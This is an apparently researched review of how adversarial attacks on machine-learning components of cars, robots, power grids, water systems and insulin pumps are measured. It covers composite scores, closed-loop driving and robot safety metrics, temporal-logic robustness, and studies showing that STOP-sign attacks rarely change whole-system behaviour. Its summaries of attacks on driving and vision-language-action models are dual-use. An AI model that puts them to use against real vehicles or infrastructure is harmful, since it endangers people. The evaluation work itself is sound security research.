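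Equipment and access are harder to quantify. The attacks that Wei and colleagues review use equipment such as printed paper, laser pointers, projectors and heat-insulating aerogel. Some require the attacker to reach the victim's camera, while others require access only to the roadside. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for rating the risk from such attacks, separates digital and physical success rates.

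Attackers who can't inspect a model often have to query it repeatedly. Dyrmishi and colleagues measure an attack's efficiency by its queries, computing time and memory, and note that limits on access can stop an attack that needs too many queries. Making 10,000 queries takes less than three hours at one query a second, but about a week on a tank with one sensor reading a minute.

Papers also need to define what counts as a query. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to attack models that answer questions about driving scenes. Its second phase tested attacks on a hidden model as well as a known one, and allowed two submissions a day for 20 days. A team could make up to 40 submissions of 200 scenes each, and so test up to 8,000 attacked scenes.

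### Composite scores

Wei and colleagues combine six measures of a physical attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1, into a score called hiPAA:

hiPAA = 0.3 × effectiveness + 0.2 × robustness + 0.2 × stealthiness + 0.1 × aesthetics + 0.1 × practicability + 0.1 × economics

Effectiveness is the share of the model's accuracy that the attack removes. Thirty people rated stealthiness, aesthetics and practicability. The economics score is higher for cheaper attacks, and Wei and colleagues estimated the cost from experience where a paper didn't give it. Robustness is the number of factors, out of six such as lighting, distance and angle, that a method takes into account. It doesn't measure how well the attack works when those factors vary.

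The researchers set the weights by their own judgement of importance, and these weights can determine the ranking. SLAP projects light onto a road sign, while TransPatch is a patch stuck to the camera lens.

| | SLAP | TransPatch |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Robustness | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Stealthiness | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Aesthetics | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Practicability | 0.65 | 0.85 |
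| Economics | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| hiPAA | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Equal weights would put TransPatch ahead of SLAP, which ranks first with the published weights. TransPatch also gets a higher practicability rating than SLAP, which is odd because someone has to stick the patch on the victim's camera. Wei and colleagues accept that fixed weights won't suit every use, and suggest that stealth and cost may deserve more weight in real attacks than in the laboratory.

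Another problem with adding the parts together is that an attack with no effect but full marks on every other part would score 0.70, which is higher than TransPatch's score.

The driving contest avoided this by multiplying its measures. The score for each question was (100 − correctness of the answer) × image similarity × 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of characters the attacker added to the question. An attack with no effect on a perfect answer scores 0. But the 0.99 is also a weight, and 69 added characters halve the score. Suppose an attack on the images alone cuts correctness to 20 at a similarity of 0.9, for a score of 72. Adding 30 characters to the question cuts correctness to 0 but lowers the score to about 67. If the factor were 0.999, the same addition would raise the score to about 87.

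Zhang and colleagues report that several teams responded to the penalty by leaving the questions unchanged and putting most of their effort into the images. The team that won the first phase wrote short phrases across all the camera views. The similarity term compares computed representations of the images, so it doesn't directly measure whether a person would notice the writing.

### Success against effort

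Composite scores hide how success changes as the attacker does more. The HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for a model-testing toolkit, recommends reporting an attack's effect as a function of effort, such as perturbation size or number of queries. Suppose two attacks on the tank's sensor have these success rates:

| Largest change allowed | 2 cm | 4 cm | 6 cm | 8 cm | Average |
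|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 5% | 15% | 90% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Attack B | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 47.5% |

A has the higher average, but B is the greater threat if the plant's alarm catches any change above 5 cm. The average also depends on where the curve ends. Without the 8 cm column, B averages 45% and A 37%. *VIPA* (2026), which attacks image classifiers with a projector, reports success at several threshold settings as well as the average, so readers can choose the part of the curve they need.

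Another option is to discount successes that required large changes. Silva (2025), in *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, multiplies the success rate by a factor that depends on the distance D between original and altered data and a threshold T calculated from the dataset. The factor is 1 up to T, then falls steadily to 0.1 at 2T. Beyond 2T, it is T ÷ [20 × (D − 1.5T)]. Silva says the discounted rate levels off near 10% of the original, but under this formula it keeps falling towards zero.

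Silva tested the method on models that classify network traffic, using 100 records. On a small neural network with scaled data, T was 12.08. HopSkipJump, a general-purpose attack that relies on many queries, swapped places with A2PM, which was designed to keep tabular data valid:

| | Success rate | Distance | Adjusted success rate | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 460 | 0.14% | 459 seconds |
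| A2PM | 11% | 2 | 11% | 1.2 seconds |

For HopSkipJump, the factor is 12.08 ÷ [20 × (460 − 18.12)], or 0.0014. The discount seems fair here because the distance includes penalties for impossible values, such as those that put a record in two categories at once. When Silva forced the categories to be valid, HopSkipJump's success rate fell to zero.

The same formula failed on a second model, based on decision trees, because Silva hadn't scaled the model's data and one feature with very large values pushed T up to 1,277,308. HopSkipJump succeeded 76% of the time and a similar method, Boundary Attack, 73%. The formula left both scores unchanged, although forcing the altered values to be valid cut the success rates to 5% and 9%. It discounted only A2PM, whose single success was a valid record.

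## Measures of physical harm in vehicles, robots and infrastructure

Success rates and perturbation sizes only describe an attack on a model. To measure physical harm, researchers have to run the whole car, robot or plant, usually in a simulator, and record what it does. Each domain measures harm in its own units, and papers within a domain use the same name for different quantities.

### Driving

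Most closed-loop driving tests send a simulated car along a set route and report some of these measures:

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Collision rate | Share of runs with a collision, or collisions per run or per kilometre |
| Rule violations | Red lights and stop signs that the car ran |
| Lane departure | Distance from the lane centre, or share of runs in which the car left the road |
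| Route completion | Share of the route driven before the run ended |
| Blocked | Share of runs in which the car stopped for longer than a set time |

The measures don't necessarily rise together. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic scenarios, caused more collisions than the methods it was compared with but scored comparatively low on several other measures.

Measured harm also depends on how a collision or lane departure is defined. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026), which tests driving models on 913 simulated scenes, counts a collision as the car's fault only if it involves the front or side of the car. If an attack makes a car brake hard for a phantom STOP sign and the car behind runs into it, the collision does not count towards the at-fault rate. For lane departure, *AD²* (2026) records the distance from the lane centre in metres at every step, whereas *Grounding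 What Shapes the Plan* counts the scenes in which the car touches a road edge. If an attack makes a car drift a metre towards the edge in every run without reaching it, only the *AD²* measure records the drift.

Many papers combine the measures into a driving score. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the rules of a public contest held in the CARLA driving simulator, use this formula for each route:

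driving score = route completion (%) ÷ (1 + sum of the coefficients of all infractions)

The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for another vehicle, 0.6 for a fixed object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. A car that completes 80% of its route, runs a stop sign and hits a lamp post scores 80/(1 + 0.25 + 0.6), or 43. If it completes the same share of the route and its only infraction is hitting a pedestrian, it scores 40, only slightly less.

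Older versions of the contest multiplied the score by a further penalty for each infraction. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the same kind of formula for Bench2Drive, a set of test routes in CARLA. CARLA changed its formula in March 2025 because entrants had found they could score higher by stopping early. For example, if a car runs one red light in every tenth of the route and each one multiplies its score by 0.7, stopping after 30% of the route gives 30 × 0.7³, or 10.3, while finishing gives 2.8. An attack that froze the car at that point would have raised its score. With the current formula, stopping gives 13.6 and finishing gives 20.

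The current score can still rate an attack that makes a car drive dangerously the same as one that makes it stop safely. Distance driven off the road adds nothing to the score but incurs no further penalty. A car that stops safely after 60% of the route scores 60, and so does a car that finishes the route but drives the last 40% along the pavement without hitting anything.

Route completion alone hides even more. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) shows this with six attacks on SimLingo, a driving model that processes camera images and language. Without an attack, SimLingo completed all ten Bench2Drive routes with no infractions. The last column below divides the collisions by the share of the route completed to give a rough rate per full route driven.

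| Attack | Route completed | Off-road rate | Routes blocked | Collisions per run | Collisions per full route driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.33% | 14.97% | 70% | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| PGD | 23.12% | 16.26% | 70% | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| AFM | 17.29% | 40.06% | 60% | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| PerC-AL | 10.63% | 26.08% | 50% | 1.4 | 13.2 |
| DiffAttack | 5.14% | 18.63% | 70% | 0.6 | 11.7 |
| NCF | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | – |

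NCF, which changes the colours of the image, is the most damaging attack when measured by route completion. It froze the car at the start of every route, so the car never left the road or hit anything. AFM, which Zeng and colleagues designed, scores as milder on this measure because the car completed 17% of the route, but it caused by far the highest off-road rate.

The worst attack is different on each of the four measures, two of which count collisions. FGSM, a simple one-step attack, caused the most collisions per run, but the car also travelled furthest under FGSM and so had more chances to hit something. Per full route driven, FGSM caused the fewest collisions of the attacks that let the car move, and PerC-AL caused the most.

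Zeng and colleagues consider freezing a low-severity outcome. That seems right for a car that never leaves its starting position, but not for one that stops in the fast lane of a motorway. In a separate test on recorded images, they count an attack as successful if it causes a collision, takes the car off the road or shifts it too far from its lane, so a freeze wouldn't count as a success.

### Robots

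Many recent robots use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers usually score them by task success. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, argue that this is a poor guide to safety, since a robot that stalls has failed its task but may not have endangered anyone. They use four measures:

- Attack success rate is the share of runs in which the robot breaks a safety rule. The rules draw on ISO/TS 15066, a standard for robots that work alongside people. They set a minimum distance between dangerous tools and people, limit speeds, and forbid contact with certain objects.
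- Action consistency is the angle between one movement and the next. Despite the name, a lower value means smoother motion, which makes the attack harder to notice.
- Action deviation compares how far the attacked and the original movements lie from the robot's average movement, allowing for how much its movements normally vary. It is zero if the two distances are always equal.
- Task success rate change is the change in task success relative to its original level. A fall from 80% to 60% is a change of 0.25.

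Action deviation can miss a large change. Suppose a robot's average sideways movement is zero, and an attack makes it move 2 cm to the right instead of 2 cm to the left. Both movements are equally far from the average, so the deviation is zero even though the robot is moving the wrong way.

*ANNIE* shows that a larger drop in task success does not always mean a more dangerous attack. When the Baku model had to put an apple on a plate, the attack caused safety violations in 70% of runs but lowered task success by only 20%. When the ACT model had to place a cup on a plate, the attack reduced task success to zero but caused safety violations in only 20% of runs. Huang and colleagues advise against comparing attacks across their three levels of severity, but these two tasks are at the same level.

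A robot can also finish its task and be unsafe in the same run. *RedVLA* (2026) added hazardous objects to scenes while leaving the task possible. The π0.5 model violated the targeted safety rule in 95.5% of runs and completed the task in 62.1%. Only 4.5% of runs were safe, so at least 57.6% were both successful and unsafe. More capable models also did worse on safety. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of its tasks when no hazard was present and violated the safety rule in 64.9% of runs with a hazard. Its improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1% of tasks without a hazard and violated the rule in 90.5% of runs with one. Less capable models may fail before they reach the hazard.

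*SABER* (2026), which attacks robots by rewording their instructions, defines attack success rate differently, as the drop in task success. This drop averaged 20.6 percentage points across six models, from 93.9% to 73.3%. *SABER* trained separate attacks to make robots take longer and to make them violate physical constraints, for example by colliding with objects or using too much force. The first made action sequences 1.55 times as long, and the second raised the number of violations by a third. On one set of tasks, however, the second attack reduced violations for the π0 model from 550.7 to 326.2 per run. The robots averaged 618 violations per run even without an attack, so most violations can't be serious accidents.

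Some studies measure how far the robot's path shifts, but this also doesn't always track task success. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) placed a textured 3 cm sphere in the scene to confuse the robot. In one setting, the attack lowered task success by 32.3%, with a trajectory deviation of 0.19. Without the part of the attack aimed at the task, success fell by 18.6%, but the deviation was still 0.18.

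Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, list the measures that researchers use for VLA models:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Safety violation rate | Share of runs with at least one unsafe action |
| Rejection rate | Share of hazardous instructions that the robot refuses |
| Task success rate | Share of tasks completed |
| Collision rate | Collisions divided by time steps, averaged over runs |
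| Safety score | Weighted sum of scores for perception, planning and execution |
| Success weighted by path length | Success (0 or 1) × shortest path ÷ the longer of the actual and shortest paths, averaged over runs |
| Attack success rate | Share of attacks that cause unsafe or incorrect behaviour |
| Performance drop rate | Fall in task success ÷ task success without the attack |
| Certified robustness radius | Proved lower bound on the perturbation needed to change the output |
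| Language-action sensitivity | How the robot's actions respond to contradictory instructions |
| Net value | Revenue from tasks minus weighted costs, such as damage and delay |
| Safety-performance trade-off | Task success plotted against violations or refusals |
| Temporal persistence | How long the effects of an attack last |

This definition of attack success combines unsafe behaviour with behaviour that is merely incorrect, which *ANNIE* separates. The collision rate falls when the robot slows down, even if it collides just as often in each run. Two collisions in 100 time steps give a rate of 2%, but if an attack makes the run 1.55 times as long, the same two collisions give 1.3%. The safety violation rate avoids this problem, but it counts a run with one light collision the same as a run with ten hard collisions.

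Li and colleagues point out that a robot can look safe by refusing every task, so safety should be reported alongside task success. Task success also needs a safety measure beside it, because a high success rate on hazardous tasks would indicate unsafe behaviour. In SafeAgentBench, a set of 750 tasks they review, even the most cautious system refused only 10% of the explicitly hazardous tasks.

### Power grids

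When a power grid runs short of electricity, the operator may have to disconnect some customers, which is called load shedding. The load shed is the demand cut off, measured in megawatts (MW). Multiplying it by the duration of the outage gives the energy not supplied, so cutting off 200 MW for three hours means 600 megawatt-hours are not supplied.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) altered the temperature forecasts that a model uses to predict electricity demand. Changes of up to 4°F could lower the predicted demand by more than 1,000 MW. In one example, the operator therefore left a 1,500 MW generator off, and demand exceeded the capacity of the running generators. The study reports how often load shedding occurred over ten weeks of data. This frequency counts a brief local cut the same as a long citywide one, so the energy not supplied would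 measure harm better.

Load shedding can also be a defence. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (Tackett, Francis and colleagues, 2025) uses machine learning to choose which customers to disconnect to stop an attack from causing cascading outages. Evaluations of such a defence should compare the total demand lost with and without it, since deliberately disconnecting some customers may prevent a much larger loss.

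An attack can make a grid more expensive to run without causing a power cut. The extra operating cost is the cost of running the grid under attack minus the cost without the attack. Suppose an attack disables 100 MW of generation that costs $20 per megawatt-hour, and the operator replaces all of it for five hours at $80 per megawatt-hour. No customer loses power, but the extra cost is $30,000. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) treats higher cost and load shedding as separate goals for an attacker. *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) instead adds the cost of replacement power to weighted penalties for overloaded lines and unsafe voltages, so its impact score depends partly on the weights.

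Totals can hide errors that cancel out. The attack in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) misleads the operator about where demand is. It could lead to an average of 14.89 MW of overgeneration and 15.47 MW of undergeneration, a net error of only 0.58 MW. These are potential errors, because the study didn't simulate how the operator would schedule the generators.

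An attacker may have to weaken an attack to get it past a detector. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* describes a measure of this called the change of attack intensity, which is how far the evasion alters the original attack. In the water tank, readings that are 12 cm too low cause an overflow. If the attacker has to reduce the error to 3 cm to avoid the alarm, the pump stops at 73 cm and the tank does not overflow.

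### Water and medicine

Harm to a water system can be measured by the volume spilled and the time that customers spend without water. In *Investigation of Cyber Attacks on a Water Distribution System* (2019), one false reading caused both a spill and a loss of supply. The attacker changed the reported level of a raw-water tank from 48% to 40%, which the controller treated as very low. The controller opened the tank's inlet and stopped sending water on to a second tank, which supplied consumers. The first tank overflowed. The second drained from 50% to 35%, which the system treated as empty, and the consumers' supply stopped.

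The size of a spill depends on how long the attack continues after the tank is full. Suppose an attack starts when the level in the 80 cm tank reaches 70 cm, and keeps the pump running. With a net inflow of 20 litres a minute, as before, the water rises 2 cm a minute and reaches the rim after five minutes. The tank then overflows at 20 litres a minute, so a 15-minute attack spills 200 litres. A four-minute attack spills nothing, even though its false readings are just as large.

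*Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) mentions a 2024 attack on Texas water utilities that made a tank overflow. The paper's own simulated attacks on two standard test networks do less visible harm, altering water flows and raising operating costs over long periods, which a measure based only on spills would miss.

Most attempted attacks on a water plant probably never affect the water. *Closing the Applied Cybersecurity Gap in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) separates the initial break-in, access to the control systems and physical impact. If 50 of 100 attempts break in, 20 reach the controls and 5 change the water flow, then 5% of all attempts cause physical harm, but 25% of those that reach the controls do. The 25% figure is the right one for judging how well the process itself withstands an attack.

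For an insulin pump, one common measure is glucose deviation, the difference between the patient's actual blood glucose and the target. Another is time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. The direction of a deviation matters, as it does in the water tank. With a target of 110, a level 60 above target is within range at 170, but a level 60 below target is dangerously low at 50. Measures of the model can't replace these measures of glucose. For example, Zhou and colleagues improved a model's error on simulated artificial pancreases, but we can't calculate from that improvement how much any patient's glucose would have changed.

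### How close a run came to breaking a rule

Most of the safety measures above count violations, so they don't distinguish a near miss from a run that stayed well within the limits. Signal temporal logic, a notation for rules over time, gives a finer score called the robustness value. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) explains that a positive value means the run kept the rule, a negative value means it broke the rule, and zero is inconclusive. The size of the value shows by how much the run kept or broke the rule.

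For the rule "always keep more than 2 metres away", the robustness value is the minimum over time of the distance minus 2. Here are two short runs, with the distance to the nearest pedestrian in metres at each second:

| | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Rule kept? | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 | Yes | 0.1 |
| Run B | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 6.0 | Yes | 3.0 |

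A yes-or-no count of violations is zero for both runs. The robustness values show that the car in run A came within 10 cm of breaking the rule, while the car in run B had a margin of 3 metres. If B is the normal run and A is the same run under attack, the attack removed almost all of the safety margin without changing the count.

*Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) gives the standard definitions for calculating the robustness value of a temporal logic rule. "Always" takes the minimum over time, "eventually" takes the maximum over time, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. For example, if a car has to slow to below 0.5 metres per second at some point before a STOP line, the robustness value is the maximum of 0.5 minus its speed over the time before the line. A car whose lowest speed is 3 metres per second gets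 −2.5 and one that slows to 0.6 gets −0.1, so both break the rule, but the second comes much closer to meeting it.

This makes robustness useful for finding failures as well as scoring them. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to search for inputs that lower the robustness value until it is negative. A yes-or-no result would not show whether the search was getting closer to a failure. *D4+* (2025) uses the same idea with a related logic to look for driving manoeuvres that an attacker could use to endanger another vehicle.

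The robustness value depends only on the worst moment, so a car that stays 1.9 metres from a pedestrian for a minute gets the same −0.1 as one that does so for a second. It also depends on the units when a rule combines different quantities. Suppose a car must stay more than 2 metres away and drive slower than 10 metres per second. If its closest distance is 2.5 metres and its top speed is 9.7 metres per second, the margins are 0.5 and 0.3, and the robustness value is the smaller of the two, 0.3. With speed in kilometres per hour, the speed margin becomes 1.08 and the robustness value rises to 0.5, although the car did the same thing. Scaling each margin, for example by its safety limit, removes the dependence on units, but someone still has to choose the scale.

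Averaging robustness over runs can also hide violations. If one run scores 3.0 and another −1.0, the average is still positive, at 1.0, even though the car broke the rule in half the runs. Evaluations should therefore report the share of runs that satisfy the rule alongside the average, and preferably the lowest value as well. Li and colleagues list this share as the satisfaction rate in one benchmark.

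## When fooling a model does not change what the system does

An attack can fool a detector in most frames and still do none of the physical harm described above, because other software processes the detector's output before it affects the brakes. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 53 papers on self-driving cars and found that most had not tested the effect on the whole system. Some papers attack or defend several components, so the review's tables have 63 entries. Of these, 47 (74.6%) tested only the component and 16 (25.4%) included a system-level test. For camera-based object detection, the most studied component, the share with a system-level test was 7.4%. An earlier review found system-level tests for every drone attack it covered.

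The difference is partly due to cost. Shen and colleagues put the price of a self-driving test vehicle at about $250,000, so they built PASS, a simulation platform for running attacks against a complete driving system.

### The PASS experiment

Their first test on PASS used three published attacks that hide STOP signs from a detector: ShapeShifter, RP2 and SIB. They combined five speeds from 10 to 30 mph with three lighting conditions and three weather conditions, for a total of 45 settings. They couldn't reproduce SIB, so they simulated its missed detections at the published rates and left out lighting and weather.

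ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames over the last 10 metres, but made the car run the sign only at 10 mph. RP2 and SIB did not make the car run the sign in any setting.

The main reason was the object tracker, which follows detected objects from frame to frame and keeps track of them through gaps in detection. In this test, the tracker added a sign to its list after 4 frames with a detection and dropped it after 40 consecutive misses, or two seconds. ShapeShifter was most reliable within the last 10 metres, and in two seconds a car covers about 9 metres at 10 mph but 13 metres at 15 mph.

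Long runs of misses are hard to produce. If frames were independent, an attack that succeeds in 90% of them would have a 1.5% chance of hiding the sign in every frame of a given 40-frame run. With 98% success, the chance would be 45%. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that even 98% success against a detector may not be enough to affect tracking.

SIB's designers proposed measuring the success rate in an attack's best 50 consecutive frames, to capture long runs. By this measure, RP2 scored 100% at 10 mph and still caused no violation. The tracker cannot tolerate 50 misses in a row, so they must have come at a point where they made no difference, perhaps before the first detection.

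Closed-loop testing has become easier since 2022. *MetAdv* (2025), for example, offers 23 digital and 10 physical attacks on a platform that can include real hardware or a real vehicle. But some "system-level" tests are open-loop. *AD²* describes tests that run the whole driving system on recorded data.

### The 2023 STOP-sign study

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested the same question in more detail. They printed STOP signs carrying the RP2, SIB and FTE attacks, put them at the roadside and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, in nine distance ranges. They then ran four object detectors on the videos and measured how often each one detected the sign in each range.

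The simulator applied these rates to a car's detections. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the simulator randomly deleted 60% of the car's detections at that distance. The car ran a complete driving system, with a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo software and standard steering and speed controllers. It approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, the usual speeds on American roads with STOP signs, and made ten runs for each combination of speed, detector and attack.

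The highest component-level attack success rate was 71.2%, for RP2 on the YOLO v2 detector. The car never ran the stop sign in these tests, but ten trials per combination are too few to rule out an occasional violation.

Wang, Luo and colleagues use braking distance to explain the result. A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs v²/2a to stop. Under hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 10 metres from 25 mph, 15 from 30 mph and 20 from 35 mph. To cause a violation, an attack must make the tracker drop the sign before the car comes within braking distance of it. At 30 mph, missed detections just beyond 15 metres therefore matter most. Between 15 and 20 metres, SIB lowered YOLO v3's detection rate only from 100% to 90.4%, so the tracker kept the sign on its list.

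### What the 71.2% contains

The published ASR is the average share of frames missed over the nine distance ranges. Wang, Luo and colleagues don't compare it with the same average for an unaltered sign, but it can be calculated from the detection rates they publish. With no attack, YOLO v2 detected the sign in 100%, 100%, 71.3% and 31.3% of frames in the four nearest ranges and in none of the frames beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the nine ranges, it missed the sign in 66.4% of frames, and RP2 raised that by 4.8 percentage points.

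The last two columns of this table come from the same calculation for each pair:

| Detector and attack | Published ASR | Missed with no attack | Added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, RP2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 4.8 points |
| YOLO v3, FTE | 53.3% | 44.5% | 8.8 points |
| YOLO v3, SIB | 53.1% | 44.5% | 8.6 points |
| YOLO v5, FTE | 41.0% | 26.0% | 15.0 points |
| Faster R-CNN, SIB | 5.2% | 0% | 5.2 points |

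RP2 has the highest ASR but added the fewest misses. Even the 4.8-point increase overstates its effect, because the average gives the range from 4 to 5 metres the same weight as ranges five times as long. When every metre is weighted equally, YOLO v2's miss rate is 72.9% without the attack and 74.1% with it. Between 10 and 20 metres, where the decision whether to brake has to be made at 25 mph, YOLO v2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

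The study reports no violations at 35 mph, even for the clean sign. This is hard to reconcile with its own explanation, because a car at that speed needs 20 metres to stop and YOLO v2 never detected the clean sign from further away than that. The study's later results for YOLO v2 cover only 25 mph, and the stated reason is that they include only cases in which the unattacked car never ran the sign. The finding that RP2 had no effect is therefore most reliable at 25 mph.

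### An attack aimed at the braking decision

Wang, Luo and colleagues then designed SysAdv, a version of these attacks that concentrates on the distances at which detection affects braking. With SysAdv, the car ran the sign in about 70% of runs on average, compared with none before. The rate varied from 10% for YOLO v5 at 25 mph to 100% for the same detector at 35 mph.

The overall ASR rose by only about a third, while the ASR within the critical distances more than doubled. A partial version of SysAdv, tested on YOLO v2 at 25 mph, shows how little the overall figure can reveal:

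| Frames missed | No attack | Original RP2 | Partial SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% | 4.4% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% | 51.2% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% | 99.3% |
| Average over all nine ranges | 66.4% | 71.2% | 74.2% |
| Runs in which the car ran the sign | 0% | 0% | 90% |

The violation rate rose from 0% to 90% when the attack success rate (ASR) rose by three points. The attack became much worse at hiding the sign at distances of 4 to 5 metres, but a car travelling at 25 mph could no longer stop in time once it was that close.

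The original attacks also caused failures in some systems. In tests of FTE on YOLO v5, the car approached at 35 mph and braked gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared. It ran the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings, which drop a sign after 6 missed frames. With the settings of Autoware, another driving system, which drop it after 5, the rate was 50%. Both rates were zero when the car braked hard. Gentle braking from 35 mph takes about 36 metres, and FTE hid the sign in nearly every frame at that distance.

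Pedestrians were also in more danger than the STOP-sign results suggest. An existing attack, a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from the detector, led to a collision in about 47% of runs on average. With YOLO v5, the collision rate was 0% at 25 mph and 60% at 35 mph.

The simulation may also understate the danger, because it deleted detections independently. On a real road, glare or a bad viewing angle can last for many frames, and a tracker is more likely to drop an object after a cluster of misses than after the same number scattered at random.

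### Four commercial cars

A research group that overlaps with both earlier teams then tested commercially available cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, from the 2025 NDSS security conference, covers four vehicle models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The researchers prepared each of the three attacks on two publicly available detectors. They tried the resulting signs on five pairings of car and sign type, since not every car recognises both STOP and speed-limit signs. They tested each of the 30 combinations of attack, detector and pairing three times at 5 mph.

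The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 failed in all three, so the rate does not mean that any given attack works one time in fifteen. Both successful combinations targeted the same car's STOP-sign recognition.

The transfer rates published in the original papers were also a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, but failed on every car. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and produced one of the two successes.

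To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only when they passed the spot. The trackers in the earlier experiments would have dropped it within about two seconds. The researchers call this spatial memorisation and think it is probably a major reason for the low success rate.

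Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its STOP-sign recognition, while the car fooled by two attacks had it. Differences between the commercial and public detectors probably matter at least as much.

### Scoring attacks on a car with sign memory

The study defines two scores based on spatial memorisation, SysHA for attacks that hide a sign and SysAA for attacks that make a phantom sign appear. Let d be the distance over which the car can normally detect the sign, v the car's speed and t the shortest detection time that puts a sign in memory. The car's approach to the sign then contains m = d/(v × t) memory segments. For example, if the car can detect the sign over 30 metres, travels at 25 mph and needs one second to memorise it, the approach contains 2.7 segments.

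As with single frames earlier, a hiding attack has to succeed in every segment and a phantom in only one. If the attack succeeds in segment j with probability fⱼ, independently of the other segments, the chances are:

hiding = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

phantom = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

Experimenters usually measure success over n distance ranges that don't match the memory segments. Each range then stands in for m/n segments, which gives the published formulas:

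SysHA = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

With five segments and 50% success in each, SysHA is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, and SysAA is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. The average success rate over frames would be 50% for both attacks.

A defence can also look effective by one score and ineffective by the other. Halving an attack's success rate in each of the five segments, from 90% to 45%, cuts the chance of hiding a sign from 59% to 2%, but cuts the chance of a phantom only from almost 100% to 95%.

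Another advantage of SysHA over the average is that ranges in which the detector always misses the sign don't affect it, because they have f = 1 and multiply the score by 1. The misses beyond 20 metres that make up most of RP2's 71.2% would not change its SysHA.

### When the phantom is the easier attack

According to the study, SysAA is always at least as high as SysHA for the same success rates. This holds when the number of memory segments, m, is at least 1. Let G be the geometric mean of the success rates f, and H the geometric mean of the failure rates 1 − f. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, and the ordinary means of f and 1 − f add up to 1, so G + H is at most 1. Raising G and H to the power m cannot increase them, so Gᵐ + Hᵐ is also at most 1. SysHA is Gᵐ and SysAA is 1 − Hᵐ, so SysAA is at least SysHA.

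With less than one segment, the order can reverse. At m = 0.5 and a success rate of 50%, SysHA is 71% and SysAA is 29%. This doesn't affect the study's results, because a car that detects signs from 30 metres and needs a full second to memorise them would have to travel faster than 67 mph to have less than one segment.

The assumption that segments are independent is more serious. Suppose that, because of the light, the attack has a 90% chance of success in each segment on half of all approaches and a 10% chance on the other half. The average is still 50%, but over five segments the chance of hiding the sign is now 29.5% instead of 3.1%, and the chance of a phantom is 70.5% instead of 96.9%. If the attack either works for the whole approach or not at all, both chances are 50%. Hiding the sign can never be more likely than creating a phantom, because an attack that succeeds in every segment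 has also succeeded in at least one, but the gap between the two chances depends on how strongly the segments are linked.

The road tests suggest that the links are strong, since no combination had mixed results. If an attack had a true success rate of 50%, three independent runs would all give the same result only a quarter of the time.

### Old attacks with new scores

The researchers rescored the three hiding attacks on the detectors that the attackers had designed them for:

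| Attack | Average over frames | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

On six other detectors, the average over frames was 39.1% and the average SysHA was 12.6%. RP2 had a higher SysHA on these detectors (14.5%) than on its original target, despite a lower average over frames. That can happen if one or two of the six miss the sign at every distance, because consistent misses raise SysHA.

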